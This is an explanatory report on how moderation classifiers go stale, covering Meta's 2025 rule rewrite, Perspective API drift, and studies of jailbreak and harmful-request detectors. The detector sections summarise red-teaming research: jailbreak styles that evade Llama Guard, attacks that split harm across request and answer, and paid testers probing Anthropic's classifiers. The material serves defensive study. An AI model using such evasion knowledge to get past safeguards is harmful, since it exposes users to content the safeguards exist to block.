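Suppose a revised rule changes the correct label of 200 posts in a test set of 1,000 borderline posts. A classifier that reproduces the old rule perfectly now matches the new rule on the other 800, or 80%. More data labelled under the old rule can't raise that score, because it only teaches the classifier the old rule.

Real classifiers also make mistakes of their own. Let a be the share of posts on which a classifier agrees with the old rule, and suppose its mistakes are as common on the 200 affected posts as on the rest. On those 200, it matches the new rule only where it got the old one wrong, so

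agreement with the new rule = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a.

Suppose a new rule reverses the correct label, "allowed" or "violating", for 20% of posts, and a classifier agrees with the old rule equally often on those posts and the rest. If training on more data labeled under the old rule raises that agreement from 80% to 95%, agreement with the new rule rises from 68% to 77% overall but falls from 20% to 5% on the affected posts.

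Old data can also make a classifier worse overall if a team mixes it with new labels. Suppose a team has 2,000 examples labelled under the new rule, and the rule change affects 400 of them. The team then adds 10,000 older examples, including 2,000 of the affected kind that carry the opposite label. Old labels now outnumber new ones by five to one on the affected posts, so the classifier will probably follow the old rule there. The other 8,000 old examples are still correct, so the team would do better to relabel or remove only the 2,000 outdated ones.

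The type of error depends on whether the rule became looser or stricter. For both cases, the table shows a classifier that applies the old rule perfectly.

| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Posts violating the old rule, all flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Posts violating the new rule | 100 | 300 |
| Agreement with the new rule | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 33% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 33% |

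On live traffic, agreement would look much better. If the old rule banned 0.3% of posts and the new one bans 0.1%, the old classifier classifies 99.8% of posts correctly, but its precision is still 33%.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them *Hateful Conduct*. The document contains the current rules and a marked-up comparison with the previous version. Some labels changed, some stayed the same, and some are hard to determine from the text.

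| Content | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an ethnic group to insects | Banned | Banned |
| Calling people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender | Banned | Allowed |
| Arguing that women shouldn't hold certain military, police or teaching jobs | Banned | Allowed |
| Calling transgender people "it" | Banned by name | No longer listed |
| Comparing Black people to farm equipment | Banned as a comparison to an object | Banned as a harmful stereotype |
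| "I hate" followed by a protected group | Banned by name | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Meta deleted "I hate" from its list of banned expressions but still says in general terms that it removes expressions of contempt. Two careful annotators could reasonably disagree about such a post until Meta gave them more guidance.

Relabelling old data therefore takes more than searching for deleted lines. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, listed newly permitted content for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The list includes the farm equipment comparison, but Meta had only moved that line to another part of the rules.

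Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta kept looking proactively for illegal and high-severity content but began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. These steps affect which violations Meta acts on but don't change what counts as a violation.

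Raising a classifier's threshold can't replace relabelling its training data when the rules change. A classifier trained on the old rules may assign a 97% probability of hate speech to a post calling gay people mentally ill, and would flag it at almost any threshold, even if the new rules allow it. Meta's list of repairs doesn't mention relabelling training data. Past decisions can also go out of date. In December 2025 Meta said it would review banned accounts, partly to avoid enforcing "policies that no longer exist".

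### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It reported halving its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

A company can cut mistakes simply by removing less content. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. Removals following user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, if that is what the article means by "public reports". On Facebook, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook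 sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Suppose 15 of every 100 removals were wrong before the change. If Meta then removed half as much and 10% of its removals were wrong, about the rate it reported in late 2025, mistakes would fall from 15 to 5. Removing less would account for 7.5 of the 10 avoided mistakes, and better accuracy for 2.5. This is a rough estimate because the published figures cover different countries and periods. The definition of a mistake also changed, since removing a post that the new rules permit is now an error.

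### Did users see more abuse?

A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. But Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, and less content counts as hateful under looser rules. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views showed hateful content under the old rules, and the new rules permit the content in 3 of those. If nothing else changed, measured prevalence would fall to 7. If measured prevalence stayed at 10, views of content that breaks the new rules would have risen by 43%, from 7 to 10 in every 10,000.

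A fair comparison would require judging samples from both periods by the same rules. Meta hasn't published one, though a benchmark based on the Chinese platform RedNote has labels from before and after a rule change.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used Meta's current rules to judge comments from both before and after the rules changed. WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments on posts by 100 members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before and after the change, and used language models to find those likely to break the current rules. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* reports 24,000 abusive comments before the change and 78,000 after.

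But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, which Ynetnews links to Meta's decision to recommend more political content. The rates below are calculated from those totals.

| Category | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
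| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The politicians received about four times as many threats and hateful comments, which matters to them regardless of how many other comments they get. As a share of all comments, threats and hate rose by about 70%, while bullying didn't rise.

The language models' accuracy was about 79%. This can't be their accuracy on all comments, because they flagged only about 1% of them, and a 21% error rate would mean that about a fifth of all comments were abuse that the models missed. The figure is more likely the share of correct decisions in a sample that contained many flagged comments.

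The study can't isolate the effect of the rewrite. It counted only comments that break the current rules, so it leaves out any that the rewrite newly permitted. The two periods also fall on either side of a change of president, and unlike the study of Instagram's hashtag ban, this one had no other platform for comparison. Weaker enforcement could plausibly have caused the higher rates, but so could angrier politics.

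Timing also makes another study hard to interpret. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used its own classifier on 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to The Jerusalem Post, the daily average of antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 before 4 February 2025 to nearly 30 afterwards. Meta had announced its new rules four weeks before that date, which was also the day President Trump proposed that the United States take over Gaza. The rise could reflect a delayed change in enforcement, a reaction to the news, or both.

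More direct evidence suggests that user reports are a weak replacement for automated detection. In early 2026, ADL researchers reported 253 Instagram posts and accounts that they considered violations, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. However, the researchers chose the material themselves, and there is no earlier test to compare the result with.

### When a rule becomes stricter

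Facebook allowed Holocaust denial until October 2020, then banned it. A post denying the Holocaust could therefore be correctly labeled as acceptable in 2019 and as a violation a year later. A classifier trained on the older labels would have learned to let such posts through.

When a rule becomes stricter, a classifier trained on the old rule misses posts that are now banned. These misses are harder to notice than the wrongful removals that follow a looser rule, because only the removals lead to appeals. Past removals don't include examples of the newly banned posts, since moderators were leaving them up, so the team has to search for examples and label them.

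A platform can also add a rule and later remove it. Meta used to ban claims that a protected group was spreading the coronavirus or was responsible for it. It must have added the ban after the pandemic began, and it removed the ban in January 2025. A training set that covers both changes could include the same claim with different labels, each correct when an annotator chose it. Without the date and the version of the rules for each label, a team could mistake the difference for careless labeling.

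### Changing norms and inconsistent annotators

Norms can change even when the written rule stays the same. A ban on harassment depends partly on what annotators think harassment is. In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) studied about four decades of psychology article abstracts. They found that "harassment" and "trauma" had shifted towards psychological harm, and that "bullying" had spread to new settings such as workplaces. Psychologists call this widening concept creep.

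If annotators' ideas have widened in the same way, they will now object to posts that earlier annotators accepted, and an older classifier will miss them. But the study is about how psychologists write, not how people label social media posts, so it makes this kind of label drift plausible without measuring it.

A direct test would be to have the same people label the same posts again later. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) did this with hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability in Hate Speech Labelling*, and found that people agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than annotation projects usually assume. Some labels may have changed because people changed their minds, but others must have changed because of tiredness, inattention or guesses about borderline posts.

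Even a small amount of carelessness can look like a large change in norms. If an annotator accidentally picks the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, two rounds of labelling will differ on 18% of posts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), although the annotator's views are exactly the same. To separate the two effects, a team can repeat the labelling once after a short interval and again after a long one. Let n be the share of labels that change after a week, when norms have hardly had time to move, and d the share of posts whose correct label has really changed by the later round. If the accidental errors are random and equally common throughout,

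share that differs after the long interval = n + d(1 − 2n).

If 18% of yes/no labels change when the same items are relabeled after a week, and 23% change after two years, then changing norms have altered the correct label for about 8% of items. This assumes the one-week changes are random and equally common two years later. The figure is higher than the 5-point difference because a random change sometimes restores the old label on an item whose correct label has changed. A team without the one-week check might attribute the whole 23% to changing norms.

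If the changes are due only to chance, about as many posts should move from acceptable to hateful as the reverse, whereas a widening idea of hate speech would produce more moves to "hateful".

A change in labelling can substantially change how common a type of content appears to be. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a measured rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training for the people who label its samples. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this rise to reviewer training and workflows in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could cause another jump unrelated to what people post.

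A platform can also reverse its decision on an individual post. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) describes a post that Meta left up after its first review. When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta decided the post broke its hateful conduct rules and removed it.

If annotators are equally inconsistent every month, their errors lower every month's score by a similar amount and don't make a classifier appear to decay. False drift appears when the annotators, their training or their guidelines change between test periods. The German newspaper's labels, for example, were its moderators' decisions about comments as they arrived. Justen and colleagues considered a change in the comments more likely than a change in the moderators' standards, but they didn't have old comments relabelled to check. The other studies of temporal decay described above didn't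 do so either, so it is unknown how much of their measured losses comes from inconsistent labelling.

### Perspective API

Sometimes the classifier itself changes while the posts, rules and norms stay the same. The best-documented example is Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and offered free to approved users. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 evaluated it as a classifier and 18 critiqued it. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training text for language models.

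Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded terms change and earlier versions had known biases. But users couldn't choose to stay on an earlier version, and Jigsaw warned them that scores might change without an announcement. Two researchers could send the same sentence to the same service a year apart and get different scores without knowing why.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. The dataset's creators had scored it before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023 and counted a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.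 About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, although its counts give 46%.

The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. It had scored the output of 37 models at different times, so it had used different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, since a model can move down when another overtakes it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place on the same output.

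Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. Researchers often compared new scores for their own method with older methods' scores copied from earlier papers. UDDIA, a recent method, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, but rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. Some older methods' scores fell by a larger percentage, so UDDIA looked worse against them than in the original paper.

Either the older or the newer scores could have been closer to human judgement, because Pozzobon and colleagues didn't ask people to label the disputed prompts again. The fall also doesn't show that society became more tolerant of rude language. Retraining a classifier can change the labels it gives to old text, which looks like label drift even if people's views haven't changed.

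Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After that, researchers won't be able to score new text with Perspective or rerun old experiments to check their results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so developers can compare a new classifier with it on the same text. But they can't use those scores to reconstruct the 2020 version or to find out how Perspective would have scored next year's slang. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave to annotators.

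A team that keeps the old version of its classifier after an update can still compare results over time. Suppose a platform installs a new classifier on 1 June, and the share of posts it flags rises from 1.0% in May to 1.5% in June. If the old version would have flagged 1.1% of June's posts, the new classifier accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the rise and the change in content for only 0.1. Without the old version, the platform could mistake the whole rise for an increase in abuse.

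Users of an outside service usually can't keep a copy of the model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the service has changed, and the maintainers need to rescore everything else too. Switching to another company's service may not remove the problem. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service uses a "latest" label, and the model it refers to can change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models that researchers can download, with clearly identified versions, until there is a better replacement.

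## How quickly do detectors of jailbreaks and harmful requests go stale?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model answer requests it is trained to refuse. In a test on ten months of jailbreaks from 2023, a detector that was never updated went from missing 0.2% of them to 5.5%. The people who wrote those jailbreaks weren't trying to beat that detector. Detectors showed much larger gaps in newer tests on attacks and harms that were new to them, and one company found 15 such gaps in its own safeguard classifier in about two months.

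### Why the detector is a separate model

Companies train their AI models to refuse harmful requests. But retraining a large model takes a lot of time and money, so a deployed model's refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The detector in that paper was a language model with only three billion parameters, small enough to retrain every week. A company can also update a separate detector without affecting the main model's other abilities. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that retraining the main model for safety can make it less creative.

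### Ten months of shared jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues studied general-purpose jailbreaks, which people copy and share because they work with many different harmful requests. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

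The other 3,000 are simulated, because AI companies don't publish their traffic. Piet and colleagues estimated which jailbreaks people were using from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. They found 76 suitable ones and drew ten a day, with repeats. They weighted about half of the draws towards jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then combined nearly every jailbreak in the dataset with a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

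The researchers trained one detector on the first month of data and did not retrain it. They retrained two others every week, one with the correct labels for all earlier prompts and one with labels the detector had assigned itself. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught over the whole period.

| Detector | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
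|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The stricter column matters more in practice, because even a 1% false positive rate would interrupt many ordinary users. At the stricter setting in the last month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and missed 55 of every 1,000, while the one that labelled its own data caught 99.7% and missed 3.

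### Training on the detector's own labels

In self-labelling, the current detector labels each new week's prompts, and the researchers train the next week's detector on everything collected so far, treating the detector's labels as correct. This worked as well as using correct labels, which is surprising because the detector's mistakes also go into the training data.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can work if it still recognises most examples of each new jailbreak. Suppose people use a new jailbreak with 100 requests. If the detector catches 90, the training data gains 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and the next detector will probably learn to catch nearly all of them. If it catches only 10, the other 90 are labelled benign, and the next detector learns to let the jailbreak through. In the 2023 data, the fixed detector's confidence declined gradually, which suggests that most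 new jailbreaks resembled older ones.

Self-labelling worked much less well when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught with the one-week start.

| Retraining | 1% false positive rate | 0.3% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Own labels, weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Own labels, monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
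| Own labels, every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct labels, weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, every self-labelling schedule did worse than no retraining. At 0.3%, weekly retraining helped, but retraining every two months did not. But with a full month of initial labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the data. A team with a limited budget would therefore do better to label more data at the start than to retrain more often.

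Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when they used the most uncertain half of the prompts, and to 96.8% when they used the most uncertain tenth. Both are below the 98.0% of the detector that was never retrained. A likely reason is that detectors most often mislabel the prompts they are unsure about. Model size also mattered, as a detector about a third as large caught 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with correct ones.

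The researchers ran each variation only once, and the fixed detector's score had a margin of error of about two points, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. Correct labels outperformed self-labelling by at least two points in every variation, which makes that advantage more convincing.

Self-labelling may be harder on real traffic, where jailbreaks could be much rarer than in the benchmark, which has 17%. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 99.7% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million requests, it would flag 997 jailbreaks and 999 benign prompts. If the next detector trained on those labels, half of its examples of jailbreaks would actually be benign, compared with about 0.5% on the benchmark's mix. A company could avoid this by having people check the roughly 2,000 flagged prompts, but the method would then need human labelling.

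### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Self-labelling fails when a jailbreak looks nothing like earlier ones, so Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation service checks the AI model's answer. If the answer isn't harmful, the monitor ignores the prompt.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
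3. The monitor combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small AI model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm prevents a common mistake, in which the monitor would treat a long violent story as a general-purpose jailbreak. Given such a story, the small model may ignore the substituted request and continue the story all ten times, which produces ten harmful answers but only one kind of harm.

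At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but many of the extra misses were failed jailbreaks. The self-labelling detector missed only 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so the monitor can't replace it on familiar jailbreaks.

Two kinds of computer-generated attack were absent from the training data. Among those attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-labelling detector caught 10% and 14%. Of the jailbreaks that the detector missed in the main dataset, the monitor found about 43%. Because the monitor works only after an answer has been generated, it can't prevent a jailbreak's first success, but analysts can use what it catches to decide what to add to the detector's training data.

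Piet and colleagues found that the monitor's accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. It could still go out of date, because it relies on an outside moderation service that may change and because it will miss a jailbreak that works on the protected model but not on the small one used for testing.

### What the 2023 data leave out

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. People changed their jailbreaks partly because AI companies had trained their models to resist the old ones. In the terms used above, the drift was adversarial for the AI models but organic for the detector. If people also tried to evade the detector, its recall could fall much faster than it did in the study.

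Piet and colleagues also assume no label drift. Self-labelling would handle a rule change poorly, because the detector would keep assigning labels under the old rule.

The dataset's design may also have made detection easier. Its 3,000 jailbreak examples come from 76 jailbreaks, so the same text recurs week after week with a new request attached. The jailbreaks and the benign prompts also come mostly from different websites, so a detector could learn differences in length or style that have little to do with harm. The dataset contains only single messages written by people, whereas an attacker can also spread an attempt over a long conversation. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse even when nobody targets it, but it's a poor guide to how a detector would perform against people trying to defeat it.

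### Attacks and harms the detector hasn't seen

Disguising harmful requests in an unfamiliar way can reduce a detector's accuracy much more than nine months of gradual drift. Yang and colleagues gave 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama Guard, Meta's open safeguard classifier, which caught 72%. They then rewrote each request using three jailbreak methods, keeping its harmful purpose the same. Llama Guard caught 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten requests, depending on the method.

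Scores on public tests can overstate how well a detector handles new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, a safeguard classifier from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba may have trained the classifier on some of the published prompts, but the new prompts were also written in a particular style and may have been harder.

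The best evidence from a deployed product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed its safeguard classifier after a new version was deployed on 30 March 2026. By June, Sangfor had found 15 threats that the classifier handled badly, or about one every four days. Some were new jailbreak styles, and others were plainly worded requests in new categories of harm, such as requests for help with gambling.

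The researchers tested six of the 15 in detail. The March version's F1 scores on these six ranged from 22 to 84 out of 100. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests. On one new jailbreak style, it caught 97% but also flagged 67% of the acceptable prompts written in the same style. Its F1 of 84 there was the best of the six, even though that many false alarms would have frustrated legitimate users. An unfamiliar style can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

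Sangfor chose threats that had already got past the classifier, so these scores don't measure its average performance. They do show that a general benchmark is a poor measure of performance on new threats. Six updates to the March version raised its score on S-Eval, a public safety test, only from 94 to 95, but raised its score on gambling from 52 to 98. Most of that gain came from the update aimed at gambling, since three earlier updates for other threats had raised the score only to 60.

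For each update, Sangfor's staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 labelled training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Neither figure includes the time before someone notices the threat, so users could be exposed for much longer than a day. The automated process handled 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples, and staff took over. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product.

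Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the detection of new attacks. Their detector, AdaptiveGuard, looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. In their tests it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unusual, and after the updates it still had an F1 of about 85% on ordinary prompts. But Ming and colleagues found that it never flagged false claims about territory, one of the new categories, as unusual, because the sentences looked normal. Its F1 on that category was 19%. Looking for unusual text is therefore a reasonable way to find new jailbreaks, but it can't be relied on to find new kinds of harmful content.

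### New versions and new products

The latest version of a classifier may not be better than an older one on every kind of content. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four generations of Llama Guard on examples based on Instagram's rules. The average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, with the largest gains in categories that early versions had barely covered. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But on hate speech, a common category, F1 fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

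That drop is small, but the differences outside social media are much larger. The table compares F1 scores (out of 100) for two of the versions.

| Subject of the test | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 49.7 | 62.1 |
| Finance | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Code generation | 51.0 | 39.0 |
| EU data protection rules | 64.4 | 6.0 |

Both versions classified the same examples, so changing language can't explain the differences. Meta may have narrowed what the classifier is supposed to flag, and so not see a lower score on data protection as a fault, but it would still be a problem for a company that used the older version for data protection. Language models wrote the test examples, half of them safe and half unsafe, so the scores don't predict results on live traffic, but they are a good reason to compare versions category by category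 before switching.

A classifier can also go out of date when the product around it changes. Many AI models now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a company database to carry out tasks. A harmful action may then appear in the middle of a long record of steps instead of in a user's message. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used such records to test three classifiers built for prompts and answers. None had an F1 above 10 out of 100, though the larger Qwen3Guard model it tested scored 70 on a test of conversations judged against custom rules.

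The classifiers' confidence scores were also a poor guide to their accuracy. For the smallest classifier, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy on the agent records was 49 percentage points. If a system sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, they will not see the mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence.

Pham and colleagues retrained that smallest classifier on 1,000 existing safety cases. A language model rewrote each case in several forms, including a conversation, a record of one agent using tools and a record of several agents working together. The training pushed the classifier to represent all forms of the same case similarly. Its F1 on the agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4, and its confidence gap shrank to 8 points. Without the step that made the representations similar, F1 reached only 42.6. On ordinary prompts and answers, the retrained classifier's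 F1 averaged only 0.35 points lower than before.

This is a large improvement from a small amount of data, and it suggests that much of what a classifier has learned about harm can carry over to a new format. But an F1 of 66 leaves many errors. A program that flags everything would score 67 on a test set that is half unsafe. The training data were also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method works for new kinds of harm or for tools missing from the training data.

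### How laboratories respond to new attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a classifier that checks requests could be improved using one successful jailbreak from each of several strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 similar jailbreaks per strategy, then retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of new attacks fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for unseen variants of them, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. But the researchers had prepared the variants in advance, so nobody could adapt to the updated classifier, and the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

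Anthropic's classifiers also learn from generated examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff write rules about permitted and forbidden content, which language models turn into training data. To cover a new threat, staff edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain. A policy-conditioned moderator, which reads the rules along with each request, could skip the retraining. With Anthropic's classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreaks kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

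Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust these classifiers within 1 to 10 days after someone finds a way past them, but that an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require weeks or months of work. To find new attacks, the company runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, pays people who report jailbreaks and hires contractors to watch forums and black markets.

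One such fundamental weakness led to a redesign. The older system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and testers found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and then developed versions that need less computation. Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight dangerous questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

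| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Version for production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Unlike the attackers in the 2023 dataset, these testers were trying to beat the classifiers and could learn from each failure, so their results are better evidence about deliberate attacks. The newer designs seem harder to defeat, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, so finding only one could be partly luck. The questions and payments also changed between some tests. Experts outside the paid programme found ways to defeat the two-stage version across the whole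 subject, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The tests also don't measure how long a classifier stays effective after launch. The one serious attack on the production version took 30 hours to find. That is a long time for a curious user, but a determined group could spend it, and others can reuse the attack once someone shares it.

The production version is also more closely tied to the model it protects. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the protected model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already done most of the calculation, so the probe needs almost no extra computing power, and the whole system needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the older pair used. But the probe works with the internal activity of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic would have to train a new probe whenever it replaced that model.

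## How can a team tell that its classifier has gone stale?

When a classifier misses a hateful post, the post stays up and looks the same in the platform's records as an acceptable one. Reviewers who check only flagged posts can measure precision but not recall, because they never see the missed posts. To measure recall, a team has to label posts that the classifier let through, and so few of those break the rules that a useful estimate can take tens of thousands of labels.

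Published enforcement figures can look good even when a classifier misses many violations. Meta's "proactive rate" covers only the violating content it acted on, and measures the share it found before users reported it. If Meta finds and removes 650 of 1,000 hateful posts, and removes another 10 after users report them, the rate is 98%, even though 340 posts stay up. In its transparency report for the second half of 2021, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. But when Tonneau and colleagues checked the hateful tweets in their one-day sample five months later, 80% were still online.

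The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They built a simple filter that removes news comments containing any of ten words. It was nearly 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

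### What each warning sign can miss

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Any kind of error | Small declines, unless the sample is large; abuse that labellers don't recognise |
| User reports | Abuse that upsets the people who see it | Coded terms; abuse among people who approve of it |
| Appeals | Wrongful removals | All missed abuse |
| Score distribution | Sudden changes in incoming content | Changes in rules or norms; new terms that get confident scores |
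| New-word list | Terms that spread quickly | New meanings of old words; whether a term is abusive |
| Test set of recent cases | Errors on abuse the team already knows about | Abuse nobody has found yet |

Most people who see abuse don't report it. In Britain, 12% of children aged 11 to 17 used a platform's reporting tool after seeing harmful content, according to the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 response to exposure to harmful content*, which draws on Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). Reports can also rise because people misuse them. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag content, one participant described cases where a platform suspended users from marginalised groups who had spoken out, after other people flagged them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*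 (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the prevalence of violations on Pinterest.

Score distributions are easy to monitor because they need no labels, but they are hard to interpret. In the first section's example, the classifier's recall fell from 80% to 65%, and the number of flagged posts fell from 1,790 to 1,640. The number of flagged posts would have fallen just as much if recall had stayed at 80% and the number of violating posts had dropped from 1,000 to 810. A team therefore can't tell from the drop alone whether the classifier needs retraining or there are fewer violating posts.

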